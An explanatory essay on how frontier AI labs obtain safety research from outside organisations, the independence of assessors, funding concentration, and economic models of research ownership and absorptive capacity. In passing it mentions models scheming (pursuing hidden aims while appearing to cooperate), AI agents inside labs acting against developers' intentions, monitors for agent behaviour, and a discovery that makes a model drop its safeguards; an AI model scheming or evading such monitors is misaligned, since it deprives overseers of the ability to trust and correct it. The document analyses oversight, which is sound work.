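# How frontier AI labs source safety research externally, and what this does to its independence

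## What labs obtain from outside, and what independence means

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is at most a year behind the best available. These companies also do safety research, which aims to find, measure and reduce the harm their models could do. Researchers test a model for dangerous abilities before release, train it not to deceive people, monitor what it does in use and try to work out what goes on inside it. The labs' own teams do much of this work, and other organisations do the rest. The labs hire, invest in or buy these organisations, support them with grants, or only give them access to their systems.

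Safety-tooling firms sell software or services for testing, monitoring or understanding AI models. External assessors examine a lab's models or practices and report on the risks, whether or not the lab pays them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is a prominent assessor. Some organisations do both, which causes much of the worry about independence.

### Tools, research and judgements

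A lab can get tools, research or judgements from outside, and these differ mainly in who uses them.

The lab uses a tool itself. It might be a program that flags suspicious behaviour by an AI agent, or a security test in which hired hackers try to break in. A lab can try out a monitor on cases where it already knows the right answer, and it normally wants the seller to be frank about the blind spots, because the lab will be the first to suffer from them. (This stops being true if the lab bought the monitor mostly so that it could tell regulators it had one.)

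Research produces papers, datasets and methods that anyone can use. A sponsor can still influence which questions researchers study and which results they publish. But once the work is public, other researchers can rerun the experiments and argue about them.

A judgement is an assessment of the lab that other people rely on. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on catastrophic risk from models automating research and development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents working inside the labs might act against their developers' intentions.

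Independence matters most for judgements because readers mostly can't check them. Economists call something a "credence good" if a buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the model capabilities that benchmark scores stand in for. A report based on confidential evidence is an even clearer case. Buck, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering" in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, but doesn't mean it as an insult. The term applies when a report's conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state. If an assessor writes that private facts make things look fine, readers have only the assessor's word for it.

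Labs have decent reasons for working this way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Everyone else has to rely on the evaluators' judgment, so the arrangement works only if the evaluators would report unwelcome findings.

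A lab can also want an outside judgement for its own use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2026 that an outside opinion on safety work would become more valuable, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, describes third-party assessment both as a complement to internal safety work and as a way to build confidence in safety claims. These two purposes can conflict, because a lab that wants to find its own mistakes should welcome a harsh private report but has less to gain if the report is public.

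One organisation may well supply all three. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product called Watcher. It has also done joint research with OpenAI, including tests of training meant to stop models from scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI assessing the alignment of the company's models. None of this is improper, and the skills do overlap, since people who build monitors know how monitors fail. But an organisation in this position is judging a company that is also its research partner and could be a customer.

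Buck doubts that any organisation needs to both generate facts (running a test, attempting a break-in) and analyse evidence (deciding what all the known facts imply about risk). The skills seem different, and most of the facts will probably come from the company anyway. Buck finds it odd that so many papers on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat the two as one activity. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to both verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices, though they would let an auditor that lacks the expertise subcontract or join a consortium. If Buck is right, separating the roles would have fewer drawbacks than it first appears, and an assessor could avoid supplying tools without losing much.

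### The channels

Tools, research and judgements reach a lab through seven main channels.

| Channel | What happens |
|---|---|
| Service contract | The lab pays an organisation to build, test or assess something |
| Equity stake | The lab buys a minority share in a start-up |
| Acquisition | The lab buys the whole firm and takes over its staff and products |
| Grant or free computing | The lab gives researchers money, computing time or free use of its models |
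| Donation by employees | People who work at the lab give their own money to a research organisation |
| Unpaid access | The lab lets outsiders examine models or documents, and no fee changes hands |
| Embedded team | Outsiders work inside the lab, with access to internal models, records or staff |

In practice the channels combine. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators from Accenture, a large consultancy, working inside Anthropic. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for them, which makes the arrangement both a service contract and an embedded team. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that also builds tools for analysing AI agents, has a team embedded at OpenAI without a service contract. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes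 no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing costs.

An outsider's independence is easier to judge from what they need from the lab, and what would happen if the lab withheld it, than from the name of the channel.

### Money, access, permission and jobs

Discussions of independence focus mostly on money. A firm that earns half its revenue from one lab could lose that income by publishing something damaging about the lab. Some organisations try to limit this problem by keeping commercial and public work apart. According to *Support us*, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, aims to charge industry partners at least what consultants would charge and puts any profit into its mission, mainly public research. Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares within a diversified portfolio, so it has a small financial interest in the industry's success even where it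 has no client.

Philanthropy is the main alternative, and it is uneven. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. By contrast, the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Accounting may partly explain the drop, since a charity can book a multi-year grant in a single year. But Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* similarly argues that, across the field, philanthropic support has helped to fill the gap but remains unpredictable and insufficient.

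Assessors need access as well as money, and a well-funded assessor can still lack it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before public release. They could do little to assess risks that arise earlier, while the model is being trained or used inside the company.

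Buck points out that an assessor without access must decide how to score what it cannot see. If it makes its best guess, a lab with unusually bad practices does better by hiding them. If it assumes the worst, the lab can tell everyone that the assessor has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated the labs, did something like the latter when it marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible. Either way, the lab has a good deal of power over the assessor, even if it pays the assessor nothing.

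Assessors who have seen confidential material have usually signed an agreement, and may need the developer's permission to publish. Brundage and colleagues write that developers grant this sort of access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. METR's Frontier Risk Report addresses this by stating near the top that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR on this, but they at least know what it is vouching for.

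The last need applies more to individuals than to organisations. Someone who assesses a lab may later want to work there, and even a well-funded nonprofit cannot change that by refusing the lab's money. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit roles.

Meeting one of these needs elsewhere does little to meet the others. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI still decides whether to grant its requests for more access, approves the staff Transluce sends, and can ask for redactions. Redwood relies less on labs because much of its work doesn't need their cooperation. Buck says that losing official relationships with AI developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood presumably sees less of what happens inside labs as a result, and it still needs donors.

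### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have long distinguished two senses of independence, and the distinction applies well to external safety research. Independence in fact is the freedom to reach and publish a finding regardless of what the assessed lab wants. Independence in appearance is the absence of ties that would make an informed observer doubt independence in fact.

Nobody can directly observe whether an assessor's judgment is independent, because that depends on what the assessor would have written had the evidence been worse. Observers can see an assessor's ties to a lab, or at least ask about them, so rules on independence nearly always address those. In a typical example, Anthropic stated in October 2026 that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But an assessor paid by a lab may still be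 blunt, and one with no ties may soften its criticism because it shares the lab's assumptions or wants another invitation.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as the sort of evaluator that should have employee-like access to frontier labs. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that the law on auditing would probably disqualify METR, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted.

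This is a fair point about appearance, and the evidence for it comes from METR's own candour. But it doesn't show that METR has softened a finding. METR published both the original and the updated version of its review of Anthropic's risk report, with an appendix on the differences, and an assessor bent on pleasing its host would have little reason to do that. Gyges also objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. This is a separate objection about power, because an assessor could be perfectly independent and still have no way to make a lab do anything.

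Whether an assessor looks independent also depends on the audience. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Those ties are to a movement and its donors, so a critic could object to them even if the assessor had never taken money from a lab. An assessor can look too friendly to the labs to one audience and too alarmed about their products to another. It probably cannot satisfy both by cutting ties, since most people with the expertise to do the work come from either the labs or the movement.

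A supplier's ties to its main customer or funder worry people because they may lead to vendor capture, in which the supplier's judgement comes to serve that customer or funder over time. This does not require bribery or dishonesty. Staff learn which findings cause trouble and spend more time on other questions. Over some years, customers rehire the suppliers who were easy to work with and the difficult ones shrink or move into other work, so those that remain may all sincerely believe what they write.

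The forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* compares AI safety organisations that depend on wealth from Anthropic to an institute that evaluates drugs with the manufacturer's money. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the post argues, the dependence weakens the institute's ability to say that a drug does not work. The post seems right about the mechanism, but it does not measure the effect, which is hard to do because criticism that nobody wrote leaves no record. Researchers can instead count evaluations by who conducts them and who pays for them.

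### Who funds the evaluations

The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and report how they tested it. It matched every evaluation the cards cite to the organisation behind it, then traced that organisation's funders, and mapped 519 evaluations in total.

Developers account for 68% of the evaluations. Roughly 166 come from outside, or a little over two per system card on average, and the study calls this outside layer thin. The same evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from the developers they help to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders repeatedly supports these evaluators. The study found that funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance.

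A high internal share is not by itself a problem. The Oxford paper *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (2025) recommends matching each evaluation to a suitable developer, which may be a government, a government contractor, a grant-funded third party or the company itself. This means weighing the conflict of interest when a company assesses its own model against the information and skill the work requires. For many routine tests, the company is the sensible choice. The concentration of funders is arguably the more interesting result, because it is a weakness even where no lab is involved. If two or three foundations change their priorities, several assessors could shrink in the same year.

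The 68% is a share of evaluations, so a quick in-house benchmark counts as much as an outside investigation that took months. It also covers only what developers chose to cite in a system card, so an assessor's separately published work, such as METR's review of a risk report, would not count unless a card mentioned it. The results may also differ for other kinds of harm. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) makes a related comparison of developers' and outsiders' work on bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices, and describes coverage as uneven.

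The study's biggest limitation, which it acknowledges, is that it covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Those disclosures can leave out a lab's support, as they initially did for FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI built and OpenAI used to show off its o3 model in December 2024. According to Feedbagel's *Epoch AI criticized for delayed disclosure of OpenAI funding for FrontierMath benchmark*, Epoch got most of its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy and revealed only on 20 December that OpenAI had supported the benchmark's creation. A week earlier, anyone mapping Epoch's funders from public information would have classified FrontierMath as philanthropically funded. Epoch now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry.

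Because of such hidden ties, the study probably understates how much evaluation the developers pay for. Money that lab employees give through a foundation may also appear as ordinary philanthropy. Secrecy could also distort the 68% in the opposite direction, since outsiders may have tested models under agreements that kept their names out of the system card.

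## Why a lab buys safety research, and who owns the result

Labs run about two-thirds of the evaluations that their system cards cite, and could presumably hire people to run most of the rest. They go outside partly because they lack certain skills. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outsiders may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, and a lab can't get access to classified information just by hiring more people. Outsiders also think of different tests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes assessors who use methods of their own choosing to check whether a lab's conclusions about a model still hold.

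Speed and cost are also reasons to buy safety research externally. A lab may need many testers just before a release and few afterwards. Drug companies have a similar problem with clinical trials, because drugs enter and leave development unpredictably. *Capturing Knowledge within and across Firm Boundaries* (Azoulay, 2004) reports that managers there often used this "peaks and valleys problem" to justify using contractors. A contractor with several clients can move staff between them when demand changes, which would force a company on its own to hire and fire.

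Given time, a lab could deal with most of this by hiring, but that would not make its conclusions about itself more believable. In a November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI listed trust among its aims, along with validating safety claims and guarding against blind spots. Outside assessment is also becoming an obligation. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Having to hire an auditor by a deadline gives a lab somewhat less reason to look for a demanding one.

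Drug companies did not use contractors to gain credibility. Azoulay notes that they never gave this as a reason, and that reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, generally didn't know whether a contractor had run a trial. So drug companies had little reason to send out work that their own staff would do better, whereas an AI lab does have a reason if it wants people to believe the results.

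### Paying for something nobody has seen

Suppose a start-up has found a way to make a lab's model drop its safeguards, and wants to sell the discovery. The lab can't judge what the discovery is worth until the start-up describes it, and by then the lab can fix the model without paying. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described this paradox for information in general. Patents and similar rights help, but Arrow thought that no law could turn something so intangible into ordinary property, since using information tends to reveal it. A buyer may therefore base its offer on what similar information has usually been worth, in which case the start-up gets an average price even if its discovery is exceptional.

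The paradox may be less severe than it sounds. Leppälä argues in *Arrow’s Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information* that a buyer can know beforehand whether information is relevant, and that the real doubt is whether the seller can obtain it and will report it reliably. This seems right for much of safety research. A lab knows before signing a contract that it wants to learn whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, but it is less sure that a given firm can find out. Outsiders share this doubt. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that many questions remain open about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

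Labs often avoid the paradox by paying before there is anything to disclose, but they must then write a contract for research whose outcome nobody knows. Arrow observed that military research contracts typically cover the researcher's costs plus a fixed fee, and that the researcher promises best judgement more than any specific result. Paying only for success would put too much risk on the researcher. The researcher still has some incentive to do well, because new contracts depend partly on past performance. This incentive works tolerably well when the lab is buying a tool, but it could push an assessor towards the verdict the lab would like.

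Research contracts are also incomplete, meaning they cannot specify in advance everything that matters. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and prompted them as a user would. Even a long contract from that period might have listed the questions to ask but omitted tests of agents that can carry out tasks on their own. Whoever owns the result decides what to do about anything the contract leaves out.

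### A model of ownership

The standard analysis of this problem comes from Aghion and Tirole (1994), in *The Management of Innovation*. Their model has a research unit, which looks for an innovation, and a customer, which would use it. Aghion (2016), in *Incitations à innover*, a set of lecture slides, presents a simple version in three stages:

1. The two sides sign a contract that settles who will own the innovation. They cannot yet describe it well enough to settle much else.
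2. The unit chooses how much effort to make, *e*, and the customer chooses how much to invest, *E*. The chance of success, *p(e, E)*, rises with both, but neither side could prove in court what the other had put in.
3. If the research succeeds, the innovation has a value *V*, and the two sides bargain over how to divide it.

The model is solved backwards, starting with the bargaining. If the unit owns the innovation, the customer needs the unit's agreement to use it and the unit needs the customer to make money from it, so they split the value and each gets *V*/2. If the customer owns the innovation, it can use it without paying more, so the unit gets nothing from success. The unit foresees this at the second stage and makes no effort. A fixed fee doesn't help, because the unit receives it whether or not it succeeds.

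Suppose a safety-tooling firm is trying to build a monitor worth 100 to a lab. Effort would cost the firm 15 and raise the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6. (This leaves out the lab's own investment and any fixed fee.) If the firm owns the tool, it gets 50 from success, so effort brings it an extra 0.4 × 50 = 20. That is more than 15, so it makes the effort. If the lab owns the tool, the firm gets nothing from success, so it doesn't make the effort.

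| | Firm owns the tool | Lab owns the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Firm's expected gain | 0.6 × 50 − 15 = 15 | 0 |
| Lab's expected gain | 0.6 × 50 = 30 | 0.2 × 100 = 20 |
| Total | 45 | 20 |

The lab does better here by letting the firm own the tool, because half the value of a likely success is more than the full value of an unlikely one. A lab that understood these numbers would give up ownership without asking for payment, even if it cared only about its own gain.

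The lab sometimes keeps the tool even though the total would be higher if the firm owned it. Suppose effort raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. The firm would still make the effort if it owned the tool, and the total would be 75, against 50 if the lab owned it. But the lab now expects 50 if it owns the tool and 45 if the firm does. The firm would pay the lab 5 up front to make up the difference, because ownership is worth 30 to the firm. If the firm has no cash, the lab keeps the tool and the project produces 50 instead of 75.

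Evidence from biotechnology supports this part of the theory. Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, found that research firms with more money kept more of the control rights in their alliances. Under the model, researchers should also hold more rights early in a project, when their effort should matter most, but Aghion reports that funders got a large share in early-stage projects. The explanations Aghion suggests include the heavy financing that drug research needs from the start and possibly too little data.

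A 2017 laboratory experiment, also titled *The Management of Innovation*, tested the theory on 576 participants. As predicted, ownership affected how much people invested and how they divided the revenue. Communication between the two sides reduced the cash problem, which suggests that a research firm short of cash can sometimes persuade a customer to let it keep ownership.

The customer's contribution can also matter most. When the unit owns the innovation, the customer gets only half the value and so invests less. Aghion uses this to explain why independent institutions do most basic research while companies do more of the applied work themselves. Finding a new way to read a model's internal states probably depends mainly on the researchers. But a monitor for one lab's coding agents depends heavily on the lab, which has to supply logs and engineers and needs enough expertise to use the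 result (its absorptive capacity), so there is a decent case for the lab owning that monitor.

Outside ownership can also discourage sharing. Aghion notes that if one innovation leads to a second, the research unit may withhold details of the first for fear that the customer will compete with it on the second. Similarly, a safety-tooling firm might tell a lab that its monitor works without explaining how, though the lab would need the explanation to find the monitor's blind spots.

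*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) treats who chooses what to study as the main difference between universities and companies. Academic scientists can pursue their own interests, which can be indispensable in the early stages of research, while companies can keep people focused on a goal. By this reasoning, a lab should let researchers choose their own direction on questions that nobody yet understands well, even if it pays for the work.

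### Keeping researchers on the funder's project

Funders worry about what researchers do with that freedom. In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, Lerner and Malmendier (2008) studied 580 agreements in which a company, typically a large drug maker, paid a biotechnology firm for research. Executives told them that a major concern was researchers using the money for other projects. Researchers might also prefer work of mostly academic interest.

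When the funder and the research firm couldn't name a specific drug candidate at the start, and so couldn't specify which experiments to do, the funder was more likely to take a right to end the agreement unconditionally and receive broad rights to the work. The threat of losing those rights keeps researchers on the funder's project, and the payments that come with termination discourage the funder from ending the agreement opportunistically. The pattern was stronger among research firms with the least money, but the difference from richer firms was not statistically significant.

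This is a sensible way to develop a drug, but it would be a bad way to commission an assessment, because the activities a drug company regards as a distraction include much of what the public wants from an external assessor, such as publishing and following up unexpected results. Publishing was one source of conflict between ALZA, a Californian drug-delivery company, and the Swiss firm Ciba-Geigy, which signed a research agreement in 1978. They also clashed over ALZA's scientists' work with third parties, and dissolved the collaboration at the end of 1981. A lab that could end an assessment at will and keep the results would have a lot of power over an assessor who wanted to pursue something awkward for the lab.

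### When the finding harms the customer

Aghion and Tirole's model concerns innovations that the customer wants to use. Extending it to findings that harm the customer is an inference, and the numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose an assessor discovers that a lab's model will help people with dangerous tasks if they phrase their requests in a certain way. Learning this is worth 30 to the lab, because it can fix the problem. If the finding is published, the lab will lose 60 through lost customers and trouble with regulators. A lab that owns the finding fixes the problem quietly and gains 30, but if the assessor owns it and publishes, the lab loses 30 overall. Ownership is therefore worth 60 to the lab, although it learns the same thing in both cases.

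A lab also has less reason to give up ownership of an assessment than of a tool. If it insists on owning a tool and the firm stops trying as a result, the lab doesn't get the tool. If an assessor stops trying, the lab loses the chance to fix some problems, but it also avoids their publication.

Ownership also doesn't motivate an assessor the way it motivates the owner of a tool. A tool's owner makes money because it can withhold the tool, whereas an assessor could make money from a damaging finding by threatening to publish it, which is blackmail, and a decent assessor won't do it. Letting assessors own their findings therefore protects publication but doesn't give them a reason to look for problems. That reason has to come from something else, such as a fee fixed in advance, a donor or the assessor's concern for its reputation.

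A lab that wants credibility has a reason to give up control over publication. If it can bury reports, it can commission several and publish only the most favorable, so sensible readers will discount whatever they see. Suppose a believable clean report is worth 40 to the lab, a published bad one is worth −60 on balance, and the chance of a bad one is 0.3. Agreeing in advance to publish everything then has an expected value of 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10, so the lab should agree. If the chance of a bad report is 0.5, the expected value falls to −10 and the lab would rather keep control. If readers could see the contracts, they could learn something from which labs insist on control.

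The lab has to give up control before anyone knows the result, because it will want control back if the result is bad. Milder forms of control may be reasonable, such as a short delay when the research finds a flaw that criminals could exploit. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A redaction right (a contractual right to have information removed from the report) is more dangerous because it can keep a finding from readers permanently.

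### What drug companies kept inside

Aghion and Tirole's theory concerns who should own research. Azoulay studied the kinds of research that companies were willing to outsource. The study used records of 6,826 clinical trials that 53 firms sponsored between 1995 and 1999, and interviews at six drug and biotechnology companies and seven contractors. The share of trials involving a contractor rose from 7.7% to 22.9% over that period.

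The study is about clinical monitors, who supervise the doctors running a trial. They produce data by checking that the doctors' forms match the patients' records. They also produce what Azoulay calls knowledge, by working out things nobody had specified in advance. In one trial of a drug for pulmonary hypertension, enrolment was very slow, and the monitors noticed that private clinics were far behind academic hospitals. The trial required a lung biopsy, which the hospitals could analyse the same day but the clinics had to send away. The company replaced the biopsy with a specialised X-ray, and enrolment improved greatly.

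Contractors were good at producing data. Their staff worked for several clients at once, and bonuses and promotions depended heavily on things managers could count, such as how quickly someone resolved inconsistencies in the forms. The drug companies kept their own monitors on one drug at a time and relied more on a manager's overall opinion of their work. One manager said that a contractor with a line-by-line list of duties was "less likely to notice stuff that might be going on". Economists' general explanation is that when people divide their time between work that is easy to measure and work that isn't, strong rewards for the first draw effort away from the second.

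Azoulay had no direct measure of how much knowledge a trial required and used the share of academic doctors as a stand-in, because academic careers reward discovery more than careful record-keeping. Raising that share from its average of about 61% to 100% lowered the chance of outsourcing from 17.3% to 14.0%. The effect was modest but persisted when Azoulay compared trials within the same company, and even trials of the same molecule. The "peaks and valleys" effect disappeared in the within-company comparisons. The simple averages also fit the main result, with companies outsourcing 33% of trials in pain and related areas, where the methods were fairly well understood, but only 10% in cancer, where the protocols were scientifically complex.

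The data show whether a contractor took part in a trial but not what it did, and they omit trials for which the contractor negotiated with the doctors. Azoulay expects most of the missing trials to be data-heavy, in which case the true pattern would be stronger than the data show.

Some safety work looks like data production, such as running a fixed benchmark or grading thousands of transcripts against a written rubric. Reading an agent's logs without knowing what to look for, or judging whether a lab's argument about risk is sound, looks more like knowledge production. Attempts to break a model's safeguards fall in between. A firm paid for each successful attack may deliver many variations on one trick, even though a single new kind of attack would be worth more.

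Some of the most prominent outside work consists of judgements, including METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and Apollo's assessment of alignment inside OpenAI. Drug companies found this kind of work the hardest to buy, and labs that followed their example would outsource benchmarks and keep judgements in-house. Labs probably buy judgements because a lab's favourable judgement of itself has little credibility.

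Azoulay's comparison suggests that outsiders would do this work better if they worked more like employees, with long assignments to one lab and managers who reward good judgement over countable output. Embedded assessment provides some of these conditions. But if the lab decides whether an outsider has done well, the outsider depends on it much as an employee would, and the lab loses the credibility it went outside to get.

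Control over staffing matters for the same reason. Azoulay defines outsourcing in clinical trials as giving the contractor the right to decide who works on which project. Drug companies resented losing that right, since contractors sometimes promised a team of veterans and sent beginners. Labs have the same worry about quality, and OpenAI approves the staff that Transluce sends. But when the outsiders are there to judge the lab, letting the assessor choose them protects their independence, and a lab that can veto them keeps some of the control that outsourcing normally gives the contractor.

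## How much internal expertise a lab needs to use outside research

A lab can make little use of a finding it owns if nobody there understands it. A lab that replaced its safety researchers with contractors would still receive reports and software, but it would lose the people who could tell good work from bad or knew what to change as a result.

The standard account of this problem is Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). It defines absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it, and argues that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. The argument starts from the psychology of learning, including an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Firms often acquire this background knowledge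 by doing research themselves.

Leahy and Neary (2007) note in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* that economists had long treated information as almost free to acquire. On that view, a firm has less reason to do research if it leaks to rivals. Cohen and Levinthal replied in a 1989 paper that research produces both new information and the ability to use other people's. Leaks still help rivals, but they also give each firm a reason to do research, because otherwise it can't use what the others leak.

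### The formula

The 1989 model fits on one line:

*z = M + g(S·K + T)*

Here *z* is the knowledge a firm can use and *M* is its own research. *K* is the research done by other firms in the industry, and *S* is the share of it that leaks out. *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, such as from universities and government laboratories. The firm can use only a fraction *g* of the leaked research and *T*, and *g* rises with *M*. (The 1989 paper uses the Greek letters gamma and theta for *g* and *S*.) For a lab, *K* would be other labs' safety research, and *T* would include work by academics, external assessors and safety-tooling firms.

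The model has no formula for how *g* rises with *M*. Suppose *g = M/(M + 10)* and there are 100 units of outside knowledge.

| Own research (*M*) | Share absorbed (*g*) | Outside knowledge used | Total (*z*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 33 | 38 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 50 | 60 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 67 | 87 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 80 | 120 |

A lab that cuts its own research from 10 units to 5 loses about 22 units of usable knowledge. Five of these are research it no longer does, and the other 17 are outside research it can no longer use.

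Spending the savings on contractors doesn't help much. If outside research costs the same per unit as internal research, the lab can replace the 5 internal units it cut with 5 outside units, which brings its total to 40. To get back to 60, it would have to buy 65 outside units instead of 5, raising its outside research from 100 units to 165.

These numbers are invented, and they probably exaggerate the problem for work that arrives ready to use. *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush* (Grünfeld, 2001) uses a more general version of the function, in which a firm that does no research can still absorb some outside knowledge. If that minimum share is 30%, a lab with no internal research can use 30 units of outside work, and cutting internal research from 10 units to 5 lowers the total from 75 to 58. This version might fit a benchmark that comes with code and clear instructions, but it would not fit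 a new theory of how models represent goals.

### Where the model is weak

Cohen and Levinthal assume that a firm's own research matters more when outside knowledge is harder to learn. Leahy and Neary find this plausible only up to a point, because extra staff don't help a firm learn when learning is either effortless or impossible.

The example can show this if we vary the 10 in the formula for *g*, the amount of internal research needed to absorb half of what is outside. A lab with 10 units of its own research that adds one more can use about 1.3 more units of outside knowledge if the constant is 2, 2.4 if it is 10, and 0.9 if it is 90. Hiring one more specialist therefore helps most with outside work that the current team can partly follow. If the team can't follow the work at all, the lab may need to hire several people or go without it.

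Leahy and Neary also object that in this model the share of outside research a firm absorbs doesn't depend on how much there is to absorb. In the model, a safety team that can use half of ten reports can also use half of a thousand. In an alternative they discuss, doubling the amount of outside research raises the usable amount by only about 41%, if own and outside research count equally. This seems more realistic, because someone at the lab has to read the reports. The alternative implies that a lab that commissions more work without hiring will use a shrinking fraction of it.

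The model also leaves unclear how much research firms will choose to do. Firms usually have less reason to do research when it leaks to rivals. Cohen and Levinthal conclude that the need to learn from rivals weakens this effect and might even reverse it. But Grünfeld points out that when a firm's research helps it learn from its rivals, the rivals anticipate this and have less reason to do research themselves, so every firm may end up doing less. In Grünfeld's model, total research spending rises only when the market is small or the learning effect is weak. Labs may be less worried about helping each other with safety than with capabilities, so this may matter less for them, but it is a reason not to assume that competition will make each lab keep a strong safety team.

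### The evidence from other industries

Cohen and Levinthal had no direct measure of absorptive capacity. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it when useful outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. They tested this by combining research spending figures for 1,719 business units of 318 American firms with a survey of research managers. Spending as a share of sales rose with the importance of basic sciences such as physics and biology, whose findings a company has to adapt for itself, but not with the importance of applied sciences, which are closer to what companies need. The result fits the theory, but industries that rely on basic science differ in many other ways. Leahy and Neary list several later studies that also support the theory, including one of industries in thirteen OECD countries.

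*R&D/Returns Causality* offers a different explanation for such results. A firm that does half of an industry's research would seem to have little to learn from rivals that do 5% each, so perhaps some firms spend more on research because they are better at it and get more out of it. Once the analysis allowed for such differences, absorptive capacity was no longer statistically significant, and spending more on research did not improve a firm's ability to benefit from its rivals' work. This is the most serious challenge to the theory. If it is right, a lab cannot increase its absorptive capacity by enlarging its safety budget. It would still need good people, but a few might be enough.

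*In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2006) examined whether internal research and outside knowledge are complements, meaning that each is worth more to a firm that has the other. The 2004 working-paper version used a survey of 269 Belgian manufacturers. Firms that did their own research and also acquired technology from outside made 20.5% of their sales from new or substantially improved products, about 7 percentage points more than other firms. The difference remained after adjustments for size, spending on innovation, exports and industry.

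The comparison is weaker than it looks, because two-thirds of the firms did both and only about 6% relied on outside technology alone. Another 6%, about 16 firms, did neither, and they did better than firms that did only one. This makes the test more likely to find complementarity, because adding a single activity appears to achieve nothing. Yet ten of these 16 firms had bought equipment or picked up knowledge informally, so they were not entirely inactive. "Outside technology" is a broad category that covers licences, research contracts, takeovers and hiring skilled people from elsewhere. Each firm appears only once, so the data can't show what happened when a firm started to outsource. Cassiman and Veugelers say they cannot unambiguously prove complementarity.

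A company can also outsource too much research, according to Grimpe and Kaiser's *Balancing Internal and External Knowledge Acquisition* (2010). They studied 3,966 German firms, using surveys from 2001, 2005 and 2009, and measured success by the share of sales from products new to the market. That share rose with spending on outsourced research, but by less and less, and on their estimated curve it eventually fell. Firms that did more research in-house gained more from outsourcing, and their share peaked at a higher level of outsourcing.

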